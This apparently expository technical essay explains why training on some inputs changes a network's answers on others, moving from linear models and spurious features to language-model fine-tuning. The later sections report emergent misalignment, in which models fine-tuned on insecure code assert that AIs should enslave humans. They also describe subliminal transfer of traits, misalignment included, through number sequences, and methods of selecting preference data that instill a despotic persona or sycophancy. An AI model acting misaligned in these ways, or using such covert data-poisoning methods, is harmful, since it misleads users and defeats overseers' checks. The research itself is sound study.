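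The forum post *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* suggests, with low confidence, why linear models often give a good qualitative description of networks. It assumes that networks split inputs into low-dimensional features, that the data and the correct answers are roughly linear over small regions of each feature, and that many weight updates affect only a few similar inputs. Learning within each region would then resemble linear regression. The last assumption fits poorly with the wide ReLU network above, in which a single training example moves the response to every orthogonal unit input by 0.16. Updates may become more local once a network has learned features that separate its inputs.

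## Learned features and the choice between cues

The last layer of a network doesn't receive the raw input x. It receives φ(x), the vector of activations that the earlier layers compute from x. If those layers stay fixed, the last layer is a linear model, and its response shift is

a₁ φ(x₁)·φ(x) + … + aₙ φ(xₙ)·φ(x)

The earlier bounds then hold with φ(xᵢ)·φ(x) in place of xᵢ·x. Which inputs count as nearly orthogonal therefore depends on whatever training produced φ.

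Learned features can make nearly orthogonal inputs similar, as with the photograph and the line drawing of a duck. They can also separate nearly identical inputs. If a layer multiplies the second coordinate by 100, the training inputs (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. Fitting opposite labels to them still produces a response of 100 at the test input (0, 1), but with coefficients of size 0.5 instead of 5,000. After the layer, the test input is no longer nearly orthogonal to the training inputs, since its inner products with them are 100 and −100.

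### Fine-tuning after pretraining on one task

In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) analyze an extreme case. They pretrain a deep linear network from tiny initial weights on unlimited data from a source task with correct weights β_s, then train it on n examples of a target task with correct weights β_t. Both β_s and β_t have length 1, and the angle between them is θ. The inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors.

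As in the networks of Shachaf and colleagues, pretraining leaves a single feature, the source-task response β_s·x. The last-hidden-layer representations of any two inputs with a nonzero response therefore point in the same or opposite directions, even if the inputs themselves are orthogonal.

If only the last layer is trained and there are many target examples, training multiplies the old response to every input by a factor close to cos θ, even for inputs orthogonal to all the target examples. At θ = 60°, a response of 1 on such an input falls to about 0.5, whereas a linear model on the raw inputs would leave it at 1.

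When all the layers train, the prediction is different. Let γ = n/d be below 1, and suppose the labels have no noise. Tahir and colleagues' theorem then gives an average test error of

(1 − γ)(2 − 2 cos θ)

The first factor is the fraction of input directions outside the span of the target examples, and the second is the squared distance between β_s and β_t. Their product is exactly the error of a network that learns the target task inside the span and keeps its pretrained weights outside it. The predicted response shift is therefore zero for an input orthogonal to the target examples, as in a linear model. The formula of Shachaf and colleagues also predicts zero shift, because its scaling factor is 1 when the weights have the same norm before and after fine-tuning.

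So training one layer moves the responses on orthogonal inputs further than training all layers does. It also gives lower error on these inputs, as the table shows. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

| What trains on the target task | Response where the pretrained response was 1 | Error outside the span, θ = 30° | θ = 60° | θ = 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new network, from tiny weights | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
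| Last layer only | cos θ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| All layers | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 2 |

In the theorem, full fine-tuning beats a new network only if cos θ is above ½, because beyond 60° the retained responses are worse than no response. If n is larger than d, no directions lie outside the span, and pretraining has no effect on the solution that full fine-tuning reaches.

Training only the last layer leaves an error of sin²θ that also applies inside the span, where the other two methods fit the noiseless labels exactly. It therefore does worse than a new network once γ exceeds cos²θ. A ridge penalty on the last layer increases the error, because it shrinks the network's only feature.

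Tahir and colleagues prove that several common distances between source and target datasets, which researchers have used to try to predict whether transfer will work, need not correlate with the benefit of transfer. One of these is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. For example, the inputs here have the same distribution in both tasks, so any distance that ignores the labels is zero at every θ. If we include the labels, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is (1 − cos θ)/σ², where σ² is the variance of the label noise. With σ = 0.2, it is 25 at 90° and reaches its maximum of 50 at 180°. But at 180° the target task is the source task with its sign reversed, so both tasks need the same feature, and retraining the last layer solves the target task perfectly.

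They also tested the idea on two-layer ReLU networks. The target task came from a random network of 100 hidden units, and the source task from the same network with some of those units removed. After pretraining, the inner products between hidden representations almost matched those of the source task's units. The part of the target that these features couldn't express approximately predicted when retraining the last layer would do worse than training from scratch, and the prediction improved with more target data. Networks pretrained with an intermediate amount of feature learning avoided the problem because they had discarded fewer directions.

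### How the initial scale changes the inner product

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study *diagonal linear networks*, which, unlike the networks above, are biased toward particular input coordinates. Each overall weight is the difference between two products, each a first-layer weight times a second-layer weight, so that it can start at zero. After pretraining, they reset the second layer and balance the two products so that every response is zero. They then train the network to zero error on the new task.

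They derive the penalty that this procedure implicitly minimises. For a single fine-tuning input x, setting the derivative of the penalty equal to a multiple of x gives the final weights

wⱼ = cⱼ sinh(s xⱼ)

where s takes whatever value fits the label. The constant cⱼ depends on the initial weights and usually increases with the size of the pretrained weight on coordinate j.

If the constants are large, s is small, and sinh(s xⱼ) is close to s xⱼ. The network then behaves like a linear model in which each coordinate's contribution to the inner product is multiplied by cⱼ. If the constants are small, s is large, and the exponential growth of sinh concentrates the weight on the largest coordinates of x. Anguita and colleagues call the first behaviour lazy and the second rich. Each can occur with or without dependence on the pretrained weights, which gives four regimes.

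Suppose the pretrained weights are (0.1, 1), and we fine-tune on the input (1, 0.1) with label 1. The test input (−0.1, 1) is orthogonal to the training input.

| Regime | Initial weights that produce it | Fine-tuned weights | Response to the orthogonal input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Large in both layers, or a large reset value | (0.99, 0.10) | 0 |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Small overall, first layer much larger than second | (0.91, 0.91) | 0.82 |
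| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Small and equal in both layers | (0.97, 0.30) | 0.20 |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | First layer much smaller than second | (1, 0) | −0.10 |

Only the first row agrees with the linear bound. In the second row, pretraining has made the second coordinate ten times as important as the first, so the test input is not orthogonal to the training input under the weighted inner product. That row uses the limiting form of the penalty, which is accurate only when the new weights are much smaller than the pretrained ones. The pretrained weights here are too small for that, and the exact penalty gives 0.36.

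All four regimes give the same result on inputs that share no nonzero coordinates with the fine-tuning data. Since sinh(0) = 0, a coordinate that is always zero in that data keeps a weight of zero. The bound fails here only for inputs that are orthogonal to the data because positive and negative products cancel. It fails the same way for Adam in a linear model.

Anguita and colleagues prove that no initialisation maximises both the preference for few coordinates and the preference for pretrained ones. The compromise in the third row works best when the new task needs a small subset of the features from pretraining. They tested the theory by pretraining a ResNet-18 on 98 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuning it on the other two, for 50 random pairs. As predicted, smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy on new images, and larger weights throughout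 the network reduced it. They advise caution in extending this to large networks because the theory covers only two-layer linear networks.

### A linear shortcut before a nonlinear core feature

When a network learns its own features from scratch, the features it learns first can prevent it from learning others. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a core feature that no linear model can use. Each input has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. The core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, so the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third coordinate is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, the minority group. The remaining coordinates are random.

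They train both layers of a ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent on logistic loss, with new examples at every step. Without the spurious feature, such a network is known to learn XOR from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d. When the spurious feature is present and λ is well below 1/log d, the network trained for about as many steps has an accuracy of at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, where C is a large constant. In high dimension, it therefore gets almost every minority example wrong.

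The proof follows each hidden unit through training. While the responses are still close to zero, the gradient on the weight for a single coordinate depends on that coordinate's correlation with the label, which is 1 − 2λ for the spurious feature and zero for each of the two core coordinates. A hidden unit can detect XOR only through the bend in the ReLU, where the gradient is initially smaller by a factor of about √d. Both parts of the weights grow exponentially at similar rates, but the spurious part is much larger early on.

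Once the network classifies the majority group with confidence, the logistic loss on those examples is nearly flat, so their gradients are small and the core feature almost stops growing. Examples outside the majority group still have large gradients, but there are too few of them to keep the core feature growing much within this training time.

The linear theory correctly predicts that the network learns the spurious feature first. Two examples with the same label have core parts that are either identical or exactly opposite, equally often, so their contributions cancel in a linear model. Their spurious parts nearly always match, so theirs add up. The linear theory can't describe a network that later learns XOR.

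With more exceptions, this did happen in simulations with 100 coordinates. The weight on the spurious feature rose and then fell, and some of the hidden units switched to the core feature. The other units kept the spurious one. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they analyse a simplified model of one hidden unit. After the spurious feature has reached its equilibrium, the core feature grows at the rate

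2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.28 at λ = 0.05, the proportion of exceptions in Waterbirds, and 0.014 at λ = 0.001. Reducing the proportion of exceptions fiftyfold therefore slows the core feature's growth by a factor of about 20.

### Networks that ignore most of their input

To show that a network has ignored usable features, one needs a definition that doesn't depend on naming them. Morwani, Batra and colleagues, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give one based on mixing inputs. Let P be the projection onto a small subspace of the input space, and P⊥ the projection onto everything orthogonal to it. From two inputs x and x', we form the mixture Px + P⊥x'. A network has *low-dimensional simplicity bias* if it meets two conditions:

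- Its prediction on the mixture is nearly always its prediction on x.
- A second network trained only on the P⊥ parts reaches nearly the same accuracy.

The second condition rules out the innocent explanation that the ignored part was useless.

Their main theorem concerns data whose coordinates are independent given the label. Only one coordinate separates the classes linearly, but at least one other separates them nonlinearly. If training converges, a ReLU network in the infinite-width limit, with initial weights that allow feature learning, ends up using only the linear coordinate, even though it could use the nonlinear features. A max-margin linear classifier would also use only that coordinate, because any weight on another would bring some training example closer to the boundary.

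The networks in the experiments had one hidden layer and were trained on 2,048 fixed features from a pretrained ResNet-50. P came from the leading singular directions of the trained first layer.

| Dataset | Dimensions in P | Predictions changed by replacing the P⊥ part | Predictions changed by replacing the P part | Accuracy of original network | Accuracy of network trained on P⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
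| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.8% | 36.0% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 10 | 12.0% | 89.9% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13.1% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

The figures in the fourth column can't all be near 100% because two random Waterbirds images often get the same prediction anyway. The accuracy condition holds well on Waterbirds and less well on Imagenette, where the second network lost nearly eight percentage points.

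The linear bound still holds given these results, but it is loose. Two photographs can overlap heavily in the features outside P and share none inside it. The bound then allows training on one to have a large effect on the other, but the effect will be very small in a network that ignores the features outside P.

Morwani and colleagues found that the second network, trained on P⊥, made different mistakes from the first. They also found that averaging the two networks' responses was more robust to random noise than averaging the responses of two networks trained independently.

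### Predictive features and available features

A linear model's response to a cue depends on the cue's length and on how often the cue agrees with the label. Hermann and colleagues separate these two properties experimentally. A feature's *predictivity* is the probability that its sign gives the correct label. Its *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They vary availability mainly by multiplying the feature by a constant.

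One experiment used 3,200 training examples generated from a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a less predictive shortcut, each embedded along a random direction in 100 dimensions. It compared each trained network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. Networks often preferred the shortcut when it was amplified enough, and in one example the excess reliance was 0.53. The bias grew with depth and was larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear networks, which were nearly unbiased.

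This last result is compatible with the solved linear model, where the longer feature has more influence on the output because there are too few examples to determine the weights. Hermann and colleagues' inputs vary along only two directions, so 3,200 examples determine both weights, and rescaling a feature only rescales its weight.

Their theorem that linear networks are unbiased needs a similar qualification. It treats a wide network as a fixed kernel and measures bias by how much the prediction changes as we rescale one feature, after normalising away the prediction's overall size. For a linear kernel, rescaling changes only that overall size, so the measure is zero by construction. The predictor still responds unequally to different features. If two features are equally predictive and one has four times the amplification, that feature alone produces 16/17 of the response and the other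 1/17.

According to the theorem, ReLU networks are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and distance between class means. The linear formula gives the same ordering for responses. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that each class varies little around its mean.

In images, a larger cue can be more available. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, it relied more on the colour of the larger one. On Waterbirds, they made the background less available by enlarging the bird, or by removing patches or colour from the background. Each change improved the classification of birds on mismatched backgrounds.

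### Features that predict nothing

In a linear model trained on enough data, a background unrelated to the label gets almost no weight. Each example's background contributes to the weight change with the sign of that example's label, so the contributions cancel when there are equal numbers of each label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that these contributions do not cancel in ReLU networks.

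In the data, core and background features are all orthogonal to one another. The core features have the sign of the label. Each background feature has a random strength between 0 and 1, independent of the label. A two-layer ReLU network with a fixed last layer trains on this data with weight decay and hinge loss, which is zero once a response is on the correct side by a set margin.

The cancellation fails because each hidden unit comes to respond to one class only. An example changes a unit's weights only if the unit is active on it. Suppose a unit is active on 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds, and the background has an average strength of 0.5 in both. With equal class sizes, the background's weight then receives a push proportional to

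½ × 0.9 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2

In a linear network, every unit is active on every example, and the same calculation gives ½ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.5 = 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that the background weights in such a network stay about as small as they were at the start. In the ReLU network, the total weight on background features grows to about the same order as the total on core features.

The damage appears when the background changes. If its strengths become negative at test time, the theorem gives an error that doesn't vanish, although the error on familiar data does. We can see how with two hidden units, one for each class. Let c be the core feature, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let b be the background. The response is

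max(0, c + b) − max(0, −c + b)

For a waterbird, the response is 1.5 at b = 0.5, 0.5 at b = −0.5 and zero at b = −1, where neither unit is active. But with c = 0 the response is zero for every b. If we showed this network only the background, it would seem to have learned nothing about the background, but the background can stop it from recognizing birds. This can't happen in a linear model, because adding a given pattern changes the response by the same amount whatever the input.

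This is the clearest contradiction of the linear account. It also goes beyond the fixed-kernel result for wide ReLU networks, where the shift on orthogonal inputs cancels when the labels are balanced. Here the effect appears even with balanced labels, because the hidden units have specialised.

The evidence for contamination in large networks is indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of robust pretrained models such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images. The copies matched the originals on familiar data, but on altered versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. The units in the copies had specialised by class, as the theory requires. These results are consistent with contamination, but they don't show that it caused the gap.

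### Adam and the features it learns

Adam's tendency to take equal steps along strong and weak coordinates also changes which features a network learns. *The Rich and the Simple*, by Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, compares Adam with gradient descent on two-dimensional data. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the single cluster.

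With gradient descent, all the hidden units of a ReLU network turn towards the horizontal axis, and the boundary is a straight line. The gradients also have vertical components, but these are too small to keep the units from turning. Sign descent, which is Adam without its running averages, ignores this difference in size, so some units end up on the diagonals and the boundary bends. The proofs assume unlimited data, a fixed last layer and a simplified loss. In an experiment with 5,000 examples and ordinary Adam, the boundary also bent, but test accuracy rose by only 0.32 percentage points.

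Differences were larger on data with strong shortcuts. In one experiment, the colour of a patch in the corner of each training image distinguished 0s from 1s and 2s, and the researchers swapped the colours for testing. In another, each image showed a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time.

| Test | Gradient descent | Adam |
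|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch, accuracy with colours swapped | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| Digit and vehicle, accuracy on worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit and vehicle, worst group after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

The last two rows show that much of the failure lies in the last layer. Even the network trained with gradient descent had learned features that distinguish cars from trucks, but its last layer relied on the digit. Choosing between cues in that layer is again a linear problem, and balanced data largely solve it.

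Vasudeva and colleagues also found higher worst-group accuracy with Adam on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, after tuning both optimisers. In all these tests, the shortcut was easier to learn than the core feature. An optimiser that speeds up the learning of weak features helps when the core feature is the weak one, but it can hurt when the spurious feature is weaker, as in Dragutinović and Ranganath's experiments with a faint pixel.

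### Competing features in text classifiers

Suppose a language model's activations serve as fixed features, and we train a classifier to distinguish Spanish computer code from English prose. Either language or content would fit the training data perfectly. Let u be the average change in the activations from English to Spanish, and v the average change from prose to code. If the two changes simply add, the classes differ by u + v, and a simple linear classifier points in that direction. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, Spanish prose lies at (u − v)/2, so its response is

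½(u − v)·(u + v) = ½(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)

The classifier uses language if u is longer than v and content if v is longer. This holds for any angle between u and v, and also when the features are paired the other way round, with English code against Spanish prose.

Researchers tested this kind of competition in 2026 on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They took 37 features of text, including language, formality, capital letters and lying, and trained classifiers on 663 pairs of them, in both pairings. They measured which feature decided the answer on passages where the two disagreed. They then fitted a single number to each feature, its *feature strength*, so that differences in strength matched the measured preferences as closely as possible.

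For linear classifiers on the model's activations, feature strengths fitted without a given pair of features correctly predicted, in 96.5% of cases, which of the two would win. A feature's strength closely followed how far it moved the average activations, as the formula implies. Features that affect a whole passage, such as its language, were among the strongest. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily learn another feature that happened to accompany them in its training data.

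Fine-tuning the whole model gave less regular results. Feature strengths still predicted 92.4% of the winners, but their ranking had a correlation of only 0.63 with the ranking for linear classifiers. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but hardly affected the linear classifiers. For a few pairs of features, the winner depended on how their values were matched, which the formula rules out. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but when the researchers paired confident with sad, it learned confidence. They couldn't explain which pairs behave this way. Language models wrote and labelled most of the passages, and a person only spot-checked them, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

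When the researchers added passages in which the stronger feature disagreed with the label, the effect depended on the number of such passages, not on their fraction of the training data. This was true of both fine-tuning and linear classifiers, and in this respect both agreed with the solved linear model, which gives the same rule for removing a cue.

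## Weak correlations that add up in language-model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of text can change its answers to questions on quite different subjects. Inputs on different subjects need not be orthogonal, and thousands of overlaps between them, each too small to notice, can add up to a large change. If the inputs were orthogonal, the bounds for linear models would allow little change.

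### Narrow data, broad changes

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, for example asserting that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. Training on secure code did not produce it, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching.

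Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) describe a related effect in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. After they fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, it answered unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century.

The third effect, *subliminal learning*, involves training data with no apparent meaning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to make a small OpenAI model prefer owls. They had this "teacher" continue lists of random numbers, then trained a "student", the same model without the instruction, on the numbers it produced. After training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

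Misalignment can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues generated numbers with a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code, then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Student models trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls.

Each example has to contribute very little to produce such changes. Going from 12% to 60% multiplies the odds by 11, which raises the log-odds by 2.4. If 10,000 examples, a common size for these datasets, contribute equally, each adds 0.00024.

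### Log probabilities as inner products

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain these effects by treating a language model as approximately linear in a particular sense. Let s be the system prompt, p the user's prompt and r a possible reply. They assume that

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s)·ψ(p, r)

where φ turns a system prompt into a vector and ψ does the same for a prompt and reply together. The vectors have around 10,000 coordinates. The log probability of a given reply is then the response of a linear model with weights φ(s) and input ψ(p, r).

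The log probabilities form a table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every pair of prompt and reply. The assumption is equivalent to saying that this table is approximately low rank, meaning that every row is close to a weighted sum of the same limited number of rows.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026) measured a closely related table, whose rows are openings of texts and whose columns are continuations. For OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536), and the exponent barely changed with the size of the table. A decay exponent above ½ means that the squared singular values have a finite sum, so a fixed rank can capture any given share of the table however large it grows. A smaller OLMo model had a decay exponent of 0.374 before training,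 which is below ½, and its low-rank structure appeared early in pretraining.

Still, 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the power law held exactly for an infinitely large table, a rank of 10,000 would leave about half of the total squared size unexplained. The approximation also holds only on average. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines approximate low rank by the average error over texts drawn from the model, and supports this definition with measurements on another OLMo model. The error can be small on average but large for particular replies, including the rare ones that matter most for safety.

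### How weak alignments add up

The vector v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ is the empty system prompt, represents the effect of the instruction s. The inner product v·ψ(p, r) is how much the instruction raises the log probability of reply r. We would expect it to be large and positive for the reply "I love owls" under the owl instruction.

The value should usually be positive for a number sequence written under that instruction, too. The teacher sampled the sequence with the instruction in place, and the average log ratio of such sequences' probabilities with and without the instruction is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The instruction can therefore leave a trace in the numbers whenever it changes their probabilities, even slightly.

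Analyzing fine-tuning this way requires a second assumption. The lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026) state, as a working hypothesis, that training changes φ(∅) but hardly changes ψ. Each gradient step then adds a weighted sum of the training vectors ψ(pᵢ, rᵢ) to φ(∅), so the linear model's formula for the response shift applies, with ψ in place of the raw input. If the sum of the training vectors points partly along v, the model starts to act as if it had received the instruction.

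The formula is simplest for preference data, where each prompt has a preferred reply and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, applies logistic loss to the difference between the two replies' log probabilities. The inputs are then the differences between the replies' vectors, and every label is +1. With ordinary gradient descent, all the coefficients are positive, so the contributions along v can cancel only if some inputs have negative inner products with v.

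Small inner products add up when they have the same sign, as in the earlier case of a hundred of them, and largely cancel when their signs are random. For example, if 100,000 training vectors of length one point in random directions in 10,000 dimensions, their inner products with a unit vector along v are typically 0.01 in size, with random signs. The sum of 10,000 of these vectors chosen at random has a cosine similarity with v of about 0.01. The 10,000 vectors with the largest positive inner products have an average inner product of only about 0.018, but these add up to about 175. Their components in other directions largely cancel, leaving a length of about 100, so the sum of these vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with v.

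Syla and Li also apply this account to emergent misalignment, suggesting that training on insecure code moves the model in a general "malicious" direction. An instruction to be malicious would presumably make unrequested security flaws more likely, but have less effect on flaws the user had asked for. This would explain why identical code had different effects depending on the request, since ψ depends on the prompt and reply together. The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured these inner products for the insecure-code data. Awasthi and colleagues proposed a more general version of the same idea, with overlap between gradients as a cause.

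### Experiments on ordinary preference data

If this account is right, ordinary data should contain many examples that are weakly aligned with almost any behaviour. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset for training helpful assistants. For each target behaviour, they used one model to find the examples most aligned with an instruction to behave that way. They then fine-tuned models on those examples and tested them without the instruction. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes three behaviours.

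| Target behaviour | Examples removed before training | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing up a favourite animal | Any that mentioned the animal | Replies mentioning it, on ten general-knowledge prompts |
| Answering in a particular foreign language | Any not in English | Replies in that language, on ten general-knowledge prompts |
| Taking on the persona of a despotic ruler | Any directly related to the persona | Replies that a language model judged misaligned |

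Training on the selected examples produced all three behaviours. In one reply about personal budgeting, a fine-tuned model warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill. The language experiment is the best controlled because it is easy to check that a dataset contains only English. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the selected examples also worked on models whose architectures differed from that of the model used to select them.

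Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) later replicated this result with a stricter comparison in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs for either sycophancy or misalignment, then fine-tuned that model and four unrelated ones on the selected pairs. The targeted trait increased relative to both the original models and models trained on 25,000 random pairs. The comparison with random pairs is important because, as *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* points out, fine-tuning on any data is likely to shift answers to open-ended questions.

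Aden-Ali and colleagues expected preference data to work better than ordinary examples of good replies. Ordinary examples tend to share a strong direction, such as the task they teach, which can overwhelm a weak alignment with another direction. Differences between two replies to the same prompt vary more in direction, and taking the difference removes whatever the two vectors have in common, much as centring removes a shared mean.

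They also prove that, under the linear assumptions and some mild conditions, nearly minimising the DPO loss on the selected examples changes the model's preferences in a way that correlates with the effect of the instruction. The correlation is at least some constant, but it holds over many examples together, so the model's preference for a particular reply could still move the other way.

### Why subliminal learning rarely crosses between models

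The account explains transfer between models only if their ψ vectors are similar, and some evidence suggests they are. Golowich and colleagues found that when one row of a model's table is nearly a weighted sum of other rows, roughly the same relation holds in other models. The preference experiments are also consistent with this similarity.

Subliminal learning through numbers seems to contradict it. Cloud and colleagues found that students reliably acquired a preference only from teachers with the same starting weights. The only apparent exception among the pairs they tested was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share starting weights.

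A theorem in the same study explains why a shared start helps. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then move by a small amount δ. For squared loss, the argument is short. On training input xᵢ the teacher's response now differs from the student's by about rᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ)·δ, and this is the student's residual. One gradient step moves the student's weights by η(r₁∇f(x₁) + … + rₙ∇f(xₙ)), so the inner product of that step with δ is

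η(r₁² + … + rₙ²)

No term can be negative, whatever the inputs are about, so the terms cannot cancel. The student's step is orthogonal to δ only if every training gradient is. If δ was a gradient step on some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss.

If the teacher and student start from different weights, the residuals also contain all the earlier differences between the two models. These differences can be far larger than the effect of δ, and the student's gradients may have no useful relation to the teacher's.

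The theorem is compatible with the bounds. If the gradients stay fixed, the weights of a student trained to match the teacher exactly move by the projection of δ onto the span of the student's training gradients. Its response to a question whose gradient is orthogonal to that span doesn't change. The theorem guarantees progress on the teacher's loss, which may be an average over many questions, but it doesn't guarantee a change on any particular question. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher had only received an instruction.

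We can reconcile the number results with transfer through preference data by considering how closely two models' vectors have to agree. Suppose the vectors for an example have length one in both models and differ by a vector of length 0.1. Their cosine similarity is 0.995, which is close agreement by most standards, but their inner products with a given unit direction can differ by up to 0.1, ten times a signal of 0.01. These differences mostly cancel if they vary randomly between examples, but they can outweigh the signal if they are consistent across a narrow dataset.

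Consistent differences are more plausible in number sequences than in varied preference data because number sequences are very narrow. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that fits this explanation. Draganov and colleagues found that traits could pass between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. But nobody has tested the explanation directly.

### Signals that the student doesn't learn

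A dataset can contain a trace of an instruction even if training on the data has no visible effect. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt under which an untrained model best predicts the number sequences. With sequences from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 18 of the 20 prompts they recovered named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also worked on sequences from two Llama models, whose students changed very little when trained in the usual way.

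Those students did acquire the preference when Hu and colleagues trained only the embedding matrix, which turns each token into a vector. They also acquired it when the system prompt included 16 random tokens during both training and testing. Training a different set of weights changes which gradient coordinates enter the tangent kernel, so two inputs can overlap under one training method and hardly at all under another.

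The recovered prompts also show that only part of an instruction's effect on numbers is related to animals. The average prediction loss on the Qwen sequences was 0.516 with the default system prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's actual instruction. Some gibberish prompts reduced it to about 0.45 while leaving the model's favourite animal almost unchanged. An example can therefore have a positive inner product with v without teaching the part of v that is of interest.

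*It's Owl in the Numbers* explores another explanation of subliminal learning, in which individual numbers are entangled with individual animals, so raising the probability of one raises that of the other. As evidence against this being the main cause, a comment on the post cites the original experiments, where shuffling the numbers within each reply greatly reduced the effect. The overlap seems to depend mostly on whole sequences, which is consistent with a vector ψ(p, r) for the whole reply.

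### Adapter rank and context

Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which trains an addition to each weight matrix instead of the matrix itself. The addition's *rank* limits how many independent directions it can have. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning through numbers was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Neither transferred when all the weights were trained.

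The forum post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* traces much of this pattern to the training settings. With the learning rate tuned separately for each rank, low ranks worked well with 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data, and full fine-tuning needed up to a million examples in some tests. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times helped the high ranks less than going through 25,800 different examples twice.

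This resembles the solved model of spurious features, in which the response to a shared cue grows with the number of distinct examples. A high-rank adapter may have more room to fit each sequence separately, so it may need more sequences before the shared part dominates. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the trend reversed in the post's experiment on selected preference data, where higher ranks made the model mention owls more often in its stories. The post doesn't explain the reversal.

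It also shows why one should measure probabilities as well as sampled answers. In one run with all the weights trained, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start. But the model almost never answered "cat" in the first thousand steps, because the sampling method discarded unlikely words.

Using the same system prompt as in training matters even more than the rank. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers to make it prefer wolves, with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. At rank 8, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves under that prompt, compared with 13.0% under an empty prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. The log-linear account has a separate vector φ(s) for every system prompt, so it allows training to move one and leave others nearly unchanged. However, it doesn't predict how far the others will move, which a developer would need to know.

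### What a useful bound would require

To bound how much training changes a real model's answer to one question, we would need the overlap between that answer's gradient and the gradient of every training example. Each gradient has one entry per trained weight, which can mean billions of entries. The overlaps would also have to stay small throughout training, and we would have to account for Adam, which can move the weights outside the span of the gradients.

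Comparing log probabilities with and without an instruction takes much less compute, because it requires no gradients. But it tests only the behaviour that the instruction describes. Hu and colleagues' search for a system prompt can reveal a behaviour nobody had thought to test. On random preference data, the search nearly always returned generic prompts. But it can miss effects. When they created the teacher's preference by altering its internal activations instead of giving it an instruction, only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal.

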